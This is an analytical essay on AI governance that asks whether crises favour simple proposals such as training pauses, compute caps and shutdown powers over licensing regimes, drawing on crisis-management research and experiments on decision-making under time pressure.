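# Do crises favour simple proposals? Decision-making under time pressure and the case of AI governance

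## The claim that crises favour simple proposals, and how it can be tested

Many people who work on AI governance expect governments to do little about the technology's gravest risks until something goes badly wrong, and then to act in a hurry. A common assumption is that simple proposals will then win, because a crisis shortens deliberation. Ministers and legislators would choose a measure that an adviser can explain in a minute and a president can order the same day, such as a temporary ban on training more powerful systems. A detailed scheme of licences and inspections, which takes months to draft, would arrive too late.

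The forum post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) assumes that crises open windows for new policy, and that the policies that fill them are often those "which are ready and perceived to be easy". The AI policy writer gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026), advises advocates to keep proposals "short enough to anchor a negotiation". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which a group of AI forecasters wrote in the week after an open letter from more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, recommends that the United States start with the "simplest, lowest-effort option", a pause, and move to better but more demanding rules afterwards. The economist Milton Friedman similarly remarked that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around", although he was talking about ideas that are available, which need not be short. Much of the difficulty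 in testing the assumption is that being ready and being easy are different properties that often occur together.

### The proposals in question

Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust its internal numbers over an enormous number of calculations. Training compute is the total amount of that calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. The essay Keep the Future Human observes that the only known way to build powerful general AI is through massive computations, and that these are so difficult and expensive that in one sense "not doing them is easy". Competition pushes companies to do them anyway, which is why the essay turns to governments.

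A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at some amount of training compute. For instance, a law might place duties on the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of the model's capabilities. The threshold can also be a cap. One version, in the forum post *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots. Let's be ready*, limits the computing power that anyone may use for training and lowers the limit as algorithms become more efficient. It exempts no government or military, and it requires tracking every GPU sold (the type of chip that does most AI training).

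A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary ban on a defined activity, here usually the training of more capable models. A licensing-and-audit regime lets a developer go on training or releasing powerful models, but only with official permission and oversight by independent auditors. Such regimes consist of duties that depend on one another. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes a related scheme based on incident reporting. Before releasing a frontier system, its developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the system is safe to release. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency containment. Nobody can apply the 24-hour deadline, though it looks like a simple rule, until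 the developer has written the case and an agency has the staff to receive the report.

### What makes a situation a crisis

Crisis researchers mostly use a definition that Rosenthal, Charles and 't Hart gave in 1989. It describes a crisis as a serious threat to a system's "basic structures" or its "fundamental values and norms", which forces people to make vital decisions when time is short and much is unknown (quoted in Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, *The Crisis Approach*, 2017). The three parts of the definition are threat, urgency and uncertainty.

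The threat must be to something a community considers essential, such as its safety, its health or the rule of law. It need not have done much damage yet. In an earlier chapter, also called *The Crisis Approach*, Boin and 't Hart give the examples of the American anthrax scare and the Washington sniper shootings, in which relatively few people died but fear was widespread. An AI incident with no casualties could qualify for the same reason. Urgency means that the threat seems to require an immediate response. Boin and colleagues write that climate change and future pension deficits are serious, but that most politicians don't worry about problems that extend beyond their own careers. Uncertainty concerns what is happening, what will happen next and which remedies would work, since nobody knows what a given option will do or how others will react to it.

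The assumption that crises favour simple proposals rests mostly on urgency, because a text that needs six months of drafting will not be ready in the first fortnight. Uncertainty could push in either direction. Officials who do not know how dangerous a system is cannot write finely graded duties, which favours a blunt ban. But the same uncertainty is a good reason to fix nothing in law and leave the decision to an agency, and such a delegation may be short without being a rule at all. Threat gives officials a reason to act but does not determine what form the action takes.

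Because a crisis depends on shared perception, people fight over whether there is one. Boin and colleagues describe politicians, interest groups and media who try to create a sense of crisis to push through measures that would otherwise be impossible, while others work just as hard to play the matter down. This complicates any test of the claim, because the events that everybody remembers as crises are disproportionately those that led to action, and a sample drawn from them will leave out the scares that led to nothing.

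Some writers on AI doubt that a shock would lead to useful action. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls the idea that a large enough shock will jolt the world to its senses a fantasy. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that alarm may turn into demand for more AI. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, the obvious response could be to buy AI for cyber defence. That response is easy to explain and quick to order, so the crisis would have favoured a simple proposal, but not the one that advocates of restraint want.

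### What "simple" can mean

A proposal can be simple in at least four ways: its text is short, it has few parts, outsiders can see when it is breached, or it needs few new institutions or procedures. In practice, a proposal can easily have some of these properties without the others.

A pause can be proposed in a few words, such as "Stop improving frontier models", but enforcing it could take several rules and a body of inspectors. The chips that train a model can also run finished models for customers, so an inspector has to find out what the computers inside a company are doing. AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. But a company could arrange for an outside firm to generate training data and send it back, so the group would also have companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.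 Ideally, it would also have auditors with the same access as a privileged employee.

A shutdown power has few parts. The law allows an official to order a company to switch a model off, and leaves that official to decide almost everything else that matters, such as what evidence is needed, how long the order lasts and whom it applies to. Even then, the order may not be enough. The German broadcaster DW notes that the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, would still rely on the companies' cooperation.

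A better example of a rule whose breach outsiders can see is the ban on building data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in 2026. A construction site is hard to hide, and a neighbour can report it without knowing anything about machine learning. In policy design, such a ban is called legible, meaning that a non-expert can understand the demand and recognise a violation. A legible rule may still not cover the danger. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, objects that the bill, even with its restrictions on chip exports, does not address supply chains that move abroad over time or existing computing power that companies consolidate elsewhere.

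How much machinery a proposal needs is the easiest property to misjudge from its text alone. AI Futures Project's most ambitious option would have the government tell companies that they "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". The rule is one sentence with one number, but to apply it the government would need several independent bodies, each with employee-level access to the companies, to forecast the risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would then take a weighted average of the forecasts. The group thinks this would be the best regime if run well, but that it needs more preparation and is easy to run badly. By contrast, it thinks the government could require some form of pacing today with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time".

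Anyone who predicts that the simple proposal will win has to specify beforehand which of these properties they mean by "simple". Almost any measure that passes is simple in some respect, so an advocate who chooses the property after the vote can almost always claim that the prediction was right.

### Four claims in one

"Crises favour simple proposals" can mean any of the following:

1. In a crisis, governments adopt simple proposals more often than complex ones.
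2. They adopt simple proposals sooner.
3. Simple measures last longer once they are in force.
4. Simple measures work better, in the sense that they do more to reduce the danger that prompted them.

The first claim is about rates, so a fair test has to include the proposals that failed. It would take all the proposals in circulation when the crisis began and compare the share of simple ones that became law with the share of complex ones. If the complex ones did as well or better, the claim is wrong. A few long statutes passed in an emergency would refute only the stronger view that nothing but simple measures can pass, since a tendency allows exceptions.

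Preparation is a rival explanation that also has to be ruled out. gabsherm points to the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the American bank rescue of 2008, whose terms grew largely out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. That proposal was both short and ready, so the case doesn't show which property mattered. The same essay's second example separates the two better. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents that drew heavily on a proposal that was ready but not short, a commission's list of more than 80 recommendations published nine months before the hack became public. The Option Space, which looks at cases including Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, finds that warning shots seem more likely to lead to international agreements where institutions already exist, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders,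 political incentives align and a solution is available, but it does not list brevity as a condition. If prepared complex proposals regularly beat unprepared simple ones, the first claim holds at best only because short texts are easier to have ready.

Speed should be measured separately. The cyber reporting law did pass, but only in 2022, so it counts against a strict version of the first claim but fits the second fairly well. The time should be counted until the measure binds someone, because a leader can announce a ban within hours and an agency can then spend a year defining what it forbids. It would be evidence against the second claim if detailed regimes took effect as quickly as short ones, or if short ones stalled because they lacked definitions.

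Evidence that governments repealed, rewrote or allowed simple measures to lapse sooner than complex ones would count against the third claim. The test must take into account what each measure was meant to do. AI Futures Project, for example, describes its pause as a stopgap until other rules allow training to resume, so an early end would be a success. Preparation may also help measures last, as Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues in recommending ready-made agreements with a fixed core and modular parts.

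The fourth claim fails if companies obey a simple rule and the danger remains the same. This can happen whenever the rule controls a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. AI Futures Project concedes that its three simpler options are all imperfect proxies for lower risk. Leicht goes further and sets the fourth claim against the first two. On his view, the pressure that gets a simple measure passed also removes what would have made it work. He thinks a pause is unlikely to pass, but that if it did, legislators facing an election would adopt the domestic ban and postpone the hard part, an enforceable international treaty. Computing power, capital and talent would then move to other countries.

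AI Futures Project expects a domestic slowdown to do more good than that, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from (by training their own models on the outputs) and weaker algorithms to steal. The dispute is largely about how much developers abroad depend on the American frontier, and the simplicity of the text has no bearing on that question.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

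Statistical studies of policy adoption come closest to directly testing whether simple proposals are adopted more often and faster in a crisis. They can follow many measures across many governments, including governments that declined to act, but findings from ordinary years may not hold in emergencies. Complex laws and treaties have also passed in crises, which limits how strong either claim can be.

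Other research is better at explaining why simplicity might matter. Crisis-management studies reconstruct how leaders decided under pressure, and can show whether they considered fewer options or centralised authority. In an experiment, a researcher can separate the effect of urgency from those of threat and uncertainty by giving one group less time than another, but the stakes are small and there is no legislature. Historical cases of leaders who reasoned by analogy suggest familiarity as another rival explanation, since an intricate plan may win if it resembles something that worked before. Legal analysis of fixed rules and flexible standards examines what hurried drafters gain by leaving decisions to others.

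Testing whether simple measures last and work requires a longer record. Regulators in other fields have used single numbers to stand for complicated risks, in some cases for decades, which is long enough to see how firms respond to them.

The evidence from AI governance is direct but recent. Compute thresholds are already in law, draft pause texts can be checked for omissions, and the AI incidents of 2026 gave governments an occasion to choose between simple and complex proposals. Those choices help show which proposals are adopted and how quickly, but it is too early for them to show much about how long the measures last or how well they work. Some proposals try to avoid the choice by pairing a short core, which a government could adopt at once, with detailed annexes to be written later. Their value depends on whether governments write the annexes once the urgency has passed.

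## What crisis-management research says about decisions under pressure

Crisis-management researchers study what officials did during floods, riots, hostage-takings and international confrontations. They typically choose several crises, reconstruct each from documents and interviews, and compare them. For the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, they also have transcripts of President Kennedy's meetings with his advisers.

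Case studies are good at uncovering mechanisms. If a minister signed an order without asking the agency that had to carry it out, the record may show this and the reason for it. Comparing cases also reveals how differently governments behave under similar pressure. But researchers can't use these cases to estimate how often anything happens, because they leave out forgotten scares. For example, *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands* (Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers, 2024) lists only Dutch crises that set off a large emergency response, led to an official inquiry, filled the headlines for days and still appeared in newspapers years later.

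### Hermann's propositions

The idea that crises narrow decision-making comes largely from a 1963 article by the political scientist Charles Hermann. Boin (2008), in *Crisis Management*, reprinted the article next to the 1993 paper that did most to qualify it. Hermann defined a crisis much as later researchers did, but with surprise in place of uncertainty. He set out fourteen linked propositions about the damage a crisis can do inside an organisation. He knew that a crisis could also pull people together and prompt useful innovation, but he did not examine those effects.

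One proposition is that authority contracts in a crisis. Decisions may move to higher levels, fewer people may take part, or the same few people may have to make more decisions. Another is that the organisation uses fewer of its routine channels of communication, such as regular meetings and written orders. This is compatible with the common complaint that leaders receive too much information in a crisis, because each remaining channel can carry more than anyone can read.

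The two effects can reinforce each other. When authority contracts, the people who still hold it come under more stress and so consult fewer people. They also come into conflict with other parts of the organisation, which closes more channels of communication. Units that hear nothing from above begin to withdraw and stop reporting, so the leaders may not learn that their response is failing.

Some of Hermann's evidence is statistical. Dean Pruitt interviewed US State Department officials and found that they consulted fewer people about a problem when time was short, and that the more a problem endangered American objectives, the more senior the official who had to approve the response. Most of the other evidence is historical. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, a small group met with the president and reportedly decided that the State Department would issue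 all statements. The White House press secretary learned of this too late and announced that NASA would issue bulletins as well.

An anthropologist on a small Polynesian island found himself in a position of authority when natural disasters threatened the population and the local leadership broke down. He later recalled that migration, "the obvious long-term solution", had not occurred to him until several days after the crisis. Migration is easy to describe but slow to arrange. If his experience is typical, people under pressure overlook remedies that take a long time, which are not necessarily the complicated ones.

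Hermann did not claim that it was typical. He called his cases illustrative and left it to later work to rule out other explanations. He also reported contrary evidence on conflict from an experiment by John Lanzetta, in which groups under more stress argued less. To explain the difference, Hermann suggested that moderate and acute stress might have opposite effects, or that small laboratory groups lack the factions of a real organisation.

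### The centralization thesis

Later researchers built these observations into the centralization thesis, which holds that authority moves to the top of government, and to small groups, during a crisis. Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin reviewed the thesis in "Crisis Decision Making: The Centralization Thesis Revisited" (1993) and pointed out that people use "centralization" for three different things. It can mean that a handful of executives take over decisions that many officials normally share, that national government takes over from local government, or that the executive gains emergency powers while parliament and the courts keep quiet.

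The shift of decisions to a small group at the top matters most for the choice between proposals. A bureaucracy normally passes a decision through many layers and specialised offices, which takes time. When a problem is both urgent and dangerous, officials send it up the hierarchy, partly because the lower levels can say that it lies outside their jurisdiction, and the leader gathers a few trusted people to deal with it. In a study of Soviet behaviour in crises, Hannes Adomeit observed that leaders under time pressure confer only with their most skilful, trusted and powerful colleagues, and that criticism and dissent have to wait until the crisis is over. Outside experts and the agencies that will have to carry out the decision drop out of the discussion. The argument is that the search for alternatives then yields less, and the group chooses from the few options its members already have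 in mind. Psychologists use the term threat-rigidity for a related tendency to fall back on familiar responses when threatened. Leaders may also borrow an option from an earlier crisis that seems similar.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. 't Hart and his co-authors call centralised decision-making the most widely reported and best supported way in which bureaucracies adapt to crises, and cite many studies of small groups around presidents and prime ministers. There is less evidence that the options narrow. Even if they do, the remaining options need not be simple. If one member of a small group has written a long plan, the group may adopt it because the people who would have objected are absent.

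### When authority moves elsewhere

The thesis came mainly from research on international confrontations, in which a president or monarch was plainly in charge. 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin looked at other kinds of crisis and found seven patterns that did not fit the thesis.

Authority sometimes moves to lower levels without anyone planning it, which some crisis researchers call informal decentralization. After an explosion damaged the Apollo 13 spacecraft on its way to the Moon, ground controllers gradually gave the astronauts a larger part in bringing it home. During the Dutch riots of the early 1980s, a local police commander who needed reinforcements was supposed to apply through the mayor to the provincial governor, who had to consult the Home Office. Commanders instead called colleagues directly and got permission afterwards. Overload at the top can have the same effect. In December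 1975, the Dutch crisis centre was already dealing with gunmen who had seized a train when sympathisers seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. The official plans called for national control of any terrorist incident, but the city's mayor took a leading role in handling the consulate seizure.

Formal decentralisation means transferring authority in advance. American presidents from Eisenhower onwards authorised certain military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack without consulting the president, because a surprise Soviet attack could destroy Washington. Decision-makers would have had only minutes to respond, but the drafters could make these arrangements as complex as they liked because they wrote them beforehand.

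Situational dominance means that events leave the people on the spot to decide. When fire broke out at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man in 1973, killing 50 people, there had been too little preparation for anyone to centralise the response in the time available. In 1989, East German border guards opened the Berlin Wall when they faced crowds who had heard a television announcement about freer travel.

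Leaders may also decline to act. At the Heizel (Heysel) football stadium in Brussels in 1985, fighting between fans set off a panic in which 39 people died. The Belgian interior minister let officials at the stadium decide whether to play the match, and promised to take responsibility for whatever they chose. Other authorities there considered arresting suspects at once, but judged that they had too few police. Nobody considered stopping the television broadcast. 't Hart and his co-authors treat all three as forms of non-decision, and argue that doing nothing can be a reasoned choice. Early in the Cuban missile crisis, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said it made little difference whether a Soviet missile came from Cuba or from Moscow. If his view had prevailed, the United States might have deliberately left the missiles alone.

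In paralysis, by contrast, people would act if they could. In the 25 minutes before the panic at Heizel, police officers saw the danger but could not reach their commander and were not allowed to contact anyone more senior. In strategic evasion, leaders insist that the problem belongs to someone else, as when those responsible for an industrial dispute call it a matter of law and order and leave it to the police. The remaining pattern is rivalry between agencies, or "bureau-politics".

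The paper offers eight hypotheses about when each pattern occurs, based on three conditions: how much time pressure people perceive, whether they are top leaders or on the scene, and how the organisation worked before the crisis. A "mechanistic" organisation relies on formal chains of command, while a "pragmatic" one already works through flexible project teams.

| Time pressure | Organisation | Top leaders | People on the scene |
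|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mechanistic | Further centralization | Paralysis |
| High | Pragmatic | Informal decentralization or strategic evasion | Situational dominance |
| Low | Mechanistic | Centralization and rivalry between agencies | Carrying out set procedures, with rivalry between agencies |
| Low | Pragmatic | Formal decentralization and rivalry between agencies | Many bodies acting in parallel, with rivalry between them |

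On this account, a crisis centralises a government that was already hierarchical, but time pressure alone is not enough. The hypotheses are plausible, but they need testing on cases other than those that suggested them. The authors add that culture also matters and that one crisis can pass through several patterns of control. During Apollo 13, for example, managers tightened control before loosening it.

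### The belief in top-down command

Researchers have also questioned whether centralization helps. Karl Weick argued that the person in authority is not necessarily the most competent to deal with a crisis, so concentrating authority can lead to less action or more confusion. The disaster researcher E. L. Quarantelli advised officials to ask more than they tell, and to delegate at the height of an emergency.

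In *Decision Making and Coordinating*, a chapter of *The Politics of Crisis Management*, Boin, 't Hart and colleagues (2016) describe top-down command and control as a "myth". They do not dispute that decisions move upwards, as many studies report, but they link this to the scale of the crisis. Responsibility for coordination shifts to regional, national or even international bodies when a crisis crosses boundaries or is too complex for local authorities. One of their examples is President Obama's decision to send special forces after Osama bin Laden. Obama held five national security meetings on the plans in March 2011 and gave the final order a few weeks later. The group was small but had time to deliberate, so a small group is not by itself a sign of haste.

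Choosing between options is only part of a leader's job. Boin and colleagues' 2017 chapter divides crisis leadership into seven tasks: detecting the threat early, making sense of it, taking critical decisions, coordinating the response, giving the public a convincing account of events ("meaning making"), answering for one's performance and learning lessons. A minister busy with the first five tasks may not look at a policy proposal until the last two.

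Governments have nonetheless kept concentrating power. In their study of the Netherlands, Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers describe a "centralization reflex", the idea that a crisis is better managed when power is held at the top. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and two political murders in the Netherlands, the Dutch government created a national coordinator for counterterrorism, and soon extended the role to public order and other security issues. The researchers say they cannot prove that a growing sense of crisis caused the growth of executive power. If it did, delegating power to the executive may be one kind of simple measure that crises favour.

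### Too much agreement or too little

Researchers disagree about what happens inside the small group. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for the tendency of a close-knit group to protect its consensus by avoiding awkward problems. His best-known example is the group around Kennedy that planned the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. On this view, members are too loyal, or too anxious to stay united, to say that a plan is flawed.

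Researchers who study bureau-politics have the opposite worry. 't Hart and his co-authors argue that a crisis often sharpens existing rivalries between agencies, and they cite the bitter competition between the American armed services in planning the mission to rescue hostages from Iran. A civil defence organisation or special police unit that looks incompetent in an emergency may not survive, and everyone involved can foresee that budgets and posts will be redistributed afterwards. A command centre that looks unified from outside may be a place where representatives of several organisations bargain.

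These accounts may apply at different moments. 't Hart and his co-authors expect agencies to set aside their differences when they have only minutes or hours, and to start competing again when the urgency fades. But groupthink does not require an emergency. Kennedy's advisers planned the Bay of Pigs landing in advance, without a sudden crisis forcing it on them.

Neither account predicts that the group will prefer a simple proposal. A group that avoids disagreement may accept whatever its leader already favours, whether that is one sentence or a hundred pages. It could approve a one-line ban on training more powerful AI models without asking how inspectors would check it. Rival agencies might agree on a short, vague text that each can interpret in its own way, or they might lengthen the text with a clause for everyone who has to consent. If they were considering the same ban, the agencies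 responsible for defence, trade and technology would each have a reason to ask for an exemption.

### The acute response and the later reform

All of this concerns how leaders respond during an emergency, but much of the policy that people associate with crises comes later. In the introduction to *Governing after crisis*, a volume of case studies, Boin, McConnell and 't Hart (2008) distinguish the emergency response and the task of informing the public from what follows over weeks, months and occasionally years. In this later period officials have to explain what they did, and politicians, agencies and interest groups fight over what the crisis meant and what should change.

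The acute response to a crisis lasts hours to weeks, while reform usually takes months to years. In 2000, a fireworks factory exploded in the Dutch city of Enschede, killing 23 people, and within a year a bar fire killed 14 more. The Netherlands then reorganised its emergency services into 25 regions. According to Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers, the Safety Regions Act came into force in 2010. The people who drafted that law did not face the kind of time pressure that the firefighters in Enschede had faced.

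Governments often make only modest changes with the extra time. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008) compare the aftermath of fourteen crises in *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of the 2008 volume. They distinguish "fine tuning", which adjusts procedures, from "policy reform", which changes an established policy, and from a "paradigm shift" in the ideas behind it. By their classification, six crises led only to fine tuning and seven led to policy reform, in some cases with signs of a paradigm shift. The remaining crisis, the collapse of a banquet hall in Israel, led to no change, although an inquiry had urged major restructuring. They warn that the cases were not chosen for systematic comparison, so these numbers are not rates.

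Leaders in the sample were more inclined to defend existing arrangements than to replace them. Reform tended to come when minor adjustments alone were no longer politically sustainable. This suggests that the strongest competitor to both a moratorium on AI and a licensing regime may be existing arrangements with minor adjustments. After terrorists seized the West German embassy in Stockholm in 1975, the Swedish police asked for much stronger counterterrorist forces. Prime Minister Olof Palme instead adopted a largely symbolic measure that wrote emerging practices into law. A similar response in AI would be a company's promise to tighten its internal procedures, followed by a ministerial announcement welcoming it. That response would be simple by almost any definition, but it would disappoint supporters of both a moratorium and a licensing regime.

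Detailed proposals are at a disadvantage after a crisis, but the work of Boin and colleagues suggests that this is because their rationale is easier to dispute, not because time is short. The researchers observe that investigators can usually find the immediate cause of an accident fairly quickly, and that the remedy is obvious, whether redesigning the part or dismissing the operator. Deeper causes, such as budget cuts or an organisation's culture, call for broader reform. But investigators can rarely prove that such a cause was decisive or that a given reform would remove it, so opponents can offer an equally convincing explanation. A short proposal aimed at a deep cause would have the same weakness. For instance, if a pause were justified by the claim that competition between AI companies caused an accident, opponents could object that one careless team was to blame.

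Other features of the aftermath help detailed proposals. When a crisis exposes a gap in an existing field of policy, as the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island nuclear accidents did, governments often hand the problem to a committee of experts, which tends to take it out of everyday politics. Experts on regulation are unlikely to make a one-sentence proposal. After drinking water was contaminated in Walkerton, Canada, a judge led an inquiry, and major changes followed in water legislation and in how regulators oversaw suppliers.

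An order to switch off an AI model or stop a particular training run would belong to the acute response. A few people could make that decision in an afternoon, and the research on small groups applies to it directly. An AI statute would normally belong to the later period, with its hearings, inquiries and amendments, as did the American cyber reporting law that followed the SolarWinds hack. A treaty would take longer still, because each government has to settle its position at home as well as negotiate with the others.

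The line between urgent decisions and slower lawmaking or diplomacy is not fixed. A legislature can pass an emergency law within days, and two heads of government might agree on a principle during a confrontation and leave their negotiators to write the text. What leaders announce in the first week may be hard to withdraw later. A temporary order can become the starting point for a statute, which is roughly what AI Futures Project hopes for from its proposed pause. But treaty negotiations may last for years, so leaders' lack of time to think in the first week does not mean a treaty must be short.

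### From small groups to short proposals

This research includes very little directly about simple proposals. Hermann asked how authority and communication change in a crisis, and 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin asked who decides. Neither paper compares how short and long texts fare.

Boin, 't Hart and McConnell come closest, because they at least record what governments changed, but they classify changes by depth. They class Spain's withdrawal of its troops from Iraq after the 2004 Madrid train bombings as policy reform and a paradigm shift, although a government can state that decision in one sentence. They class NASA's major overhaul of its management and safety practices after the Challenger space shuttle exploded as fine tuning. We therefore can't judge how simple a change is from how deep they say it is. The Spanish decision was also ready in advance, since the opposition had promised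 it before the bombings and won the election days after them. As with the American bank rescue, we can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of preparation.

The preference for short proposals is thus something readers have to infer from this research. The inference is reasonable for the acute phase. If a few tired people must decide without their usual experts, a measure they can understand unaided has an obvious advantage. But the same research gives at least as much reason to care about who those people are. If leaders consult only advisers they already trust, even a short proposal has little chance unless one of those advisers knows it. gabsherm's advice to keep proposals short may therefore matter less than finding a likely adviser and explaining the proposal before a crisis. Given enough time, the adviser could learn a complicated one.

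## Experiments on choice under time pressure

Experiments can isolate the effect of a deadline, which case studies of real emergencies rarely can. Psychologists have mostly run them with students who choose between gambles or form opinions of strangers, and sometimes with negotiators and small teams. The experiments show how people simplify a choice when they are rushed. This is different from showing that rushed people prefer simple options, and no participants had to choose between a short law and a long one.

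### Choosing against the clock

The most thorough way to choose between several options is to score each one on every attribute, weight the scores by the attribute's importance, and add them up. A strength on one attribute can then make up for a weakness on another. A much quicker method, the lexicographic rule, is to take whichever option does best on the most important attribute. Elimination by aspects is a compromise between the two. The chooser sets a minimum for the most important attribute, drops every option below it, and repeats this with the next attribute until one option is left. Psychologists call the two quicker rules noncompensatory, because an option rejected on one attribute can't make up for it on another.

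Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, first compared ten such rules in a computer simulation (a journal published the work in 1988). They measured time in mental steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. A rule scored 0 for accuracy if it did no better than random choice, and 1 if it did as well as weighing everything without a time limit. When they allowed only 50 steps, the accuracy of weighing everything fell to about 0.2 in one type of problem. Elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and was the most accurate rule in three of the four types of problem. Someone who studies the options one at a time may run out of time before reaching the best one, while someone who uses elimination at least looks at them all briefly. Ignoring information can therefore be a sensible response to a deadline.

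The researchers then tested whether people behave this way. Sixteen undergraduates chose between sets of four gambles, each with four possible payoffs of up to $9.99. Boxes on a computer screen hid the probabilities and payoffs and opened only when the student pointed at them, so the researchers could record what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. Each student made 40 choices, half of them with a 15-second limit, and played one of the chosen gambles for real money at the end.

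With the time limit, students opened boxes about 17 times per choice instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome (40 percent, up from 37). They were also slightly more inclined to compare all the gambles on one outcome before moving to the next, as someone using a noncompensatory rule would, but this change just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. A related measure, how unevenly students divided their time between outcomes, did meet that standard.

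In a second experiment, ten students had 25 seconds. They also worked faster, and there was weak evidence that they concentrated on the most likely outcome, but none that they changed their method. Payne and colleagues compared the two experiments and hypothesised that people first speed up, then drop less important information, and change their method only when the pressure is severe. The work is best known for this hypothesis, but they had not watched the same person go through the three stages as a deadline tightened, and with only ten students in the second experiment they could easily have missed a small change of method.

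Later researchers have supported the last step. Pachur (2022) lists time pressure among the conditions that make people rely more on noncompensatory rules, citing the original study and others from 2008 and 2016. The paper restates earlier results, so it adds no new test of the order in which the responses appear.

Practice also reduced the effect of time pressure. In the first half of the session, students chose noticeably worse with a time limit, but by the second half they chose about as well as they did without one.

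### Which attribute comes first

To see how these rules would affect a choice between AI governance proposals, suppose a minister's advisers have scored three of them from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). All the numbers are invented.

| Proposal | Effect on the danger | Enforceability | Low cost | Can be ordered this week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| Compute cap | 6 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 25 |
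| Pause | 7 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 21 |

If the minister has time to consider all four attributes and weights them equally, licensing wins narrowly. If she looks only at what she can order this week, she chooses the pause. She might instead use elimination by aspects, starting with the same attribute and dropping any option that scores below 5, which removes licensing. Applying the same minimum to enforceability then removes the pause. That leaves the compute cap, although it does not score highest on any attribute.

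The same deadline can therefore lead to different choices. If the minister were just as hurried but looked only at each proposal's effect on the danger, she would choose licensing, the most complicated of the three. Haste favours the proposal that does best on the attribute people look at first. Simple proposals benefit if that attribute is speed and they really are the quickest to order, but either condition can fail. After an accident in which a company had ignored an existing rule, people might ask first about enforcement. In a country that already had a licensing law, an official could perhaps refuse a permit faster than the cabinet could agree on a pause.

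A measure that takes effect sooner is also worth more if the danger is growing by the day, however long the minister has to think. If she counts speed double for this reason, the totals become 28 for licensing, 33 for the cap and 30 for the pause. Licensing drops from first to last, even though she has considered every number. A government that picks a quick measure in a crisis may therefore have deliberated well.

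In most experiments on deadlines, waiting carries no penalty until time runs out. *When time is money* describes two experiments in which delay itself carried a penalty. People mostly adapted well, but they earned less when their goal was to choose accurately than when it was to save effort. This suggests that taking more care can lose more than it gains when the penalty for delay is high.

### Settling on an early answer

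A second line of research deals with how soon people stop looking for alternatives. Psychologists call the desire for a definite answer the need for closure. Some people have more of it than others, but circumstances can also raise it. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) divides its effects into two tendencies, to "seize" on an answer as soon as possible and then to "freeze" on it for as long as possible.

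Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, studied judgment under time pressure in three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They predicted that people in a hurry would rely more on the first things they learned about someone, on ethnic stereotypes, and on whatever number they started from when estimating. They expected people to rely less on these if they feared that others would evaluate their judgment and find it wrong. A follow-up, *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, reported that three more experiments strongly confirmed its hypotheses about first impressions, and that the results agreed with the 1983 findings.

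If ministers behave similarly, the proposal that reaches them first has an advantage. Short proposals are easier to write in a day, so they may often be first. But if an adviser had a licensing plan ready when the crisis began, a hurried minister might seize on it and resist a simpler idea that arrived two days later. The tendency to freeze on an early choice might also help a measure last, although a law's survival also depends on people who took no part in the decision, including the next government.

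Unlike most experimental subjects, politicians have to answer for their decisions, which could weaken the effect. *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired* compared students who had just taken a long final exam with students who were not tired. The tired students relied more on early information about a person, but the difference disappeared when the researchers held people accountable for their impressions. Fatigue differs from time pressure, but exhausted officials in a crisis usually face deadlines too.

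Deadlines have similar effects on negotiators. In *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003), the psychologist Carsten De Dreu found in two studies that people under high time pressure had a greater need for closure and relied more on stereotypes about their opponent. They were also less likely to give up the mistaken "fixed-pie" belief that anything one side gains the other must lose. As a result, they reached fewer integrative agreements, in which each side gives way on what matters less to it and both end up better off.

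For example, suppose two governments are negotiating over AI inspections. One mostly wants to keep inspectors out of its military sites, and the other mostly wants a complete count of advanced chips. They could agree to a full count in which the first government's own officials count the chips at its military sites under seal. Negotiators convinced that every concession was a loss might never find that deal, and might settle for a vague promise of restraint. De Dreu's study is probably the closest the laboratory evidence comes to showing that haste produces simpler agreements, since trades between issues tend to need more clauses. But a long agreement can serve neither side, and De Dreu studied how well the agreements served both sides rather than how simple they were.

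A deadline can make agreements worse, but it can also make them more likely. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which pooled earlier studies, found that negotiators under high time pressure made more concessions and were more likely to reach agreement. Time pressure had a stronger effect on how they negotiated when the matter was simple, and a weaker one when the opponent was inflexible. Simple negotiations may therefore be more likely to produce an agreement under a deadline, regardless of what the agreement then achieves.

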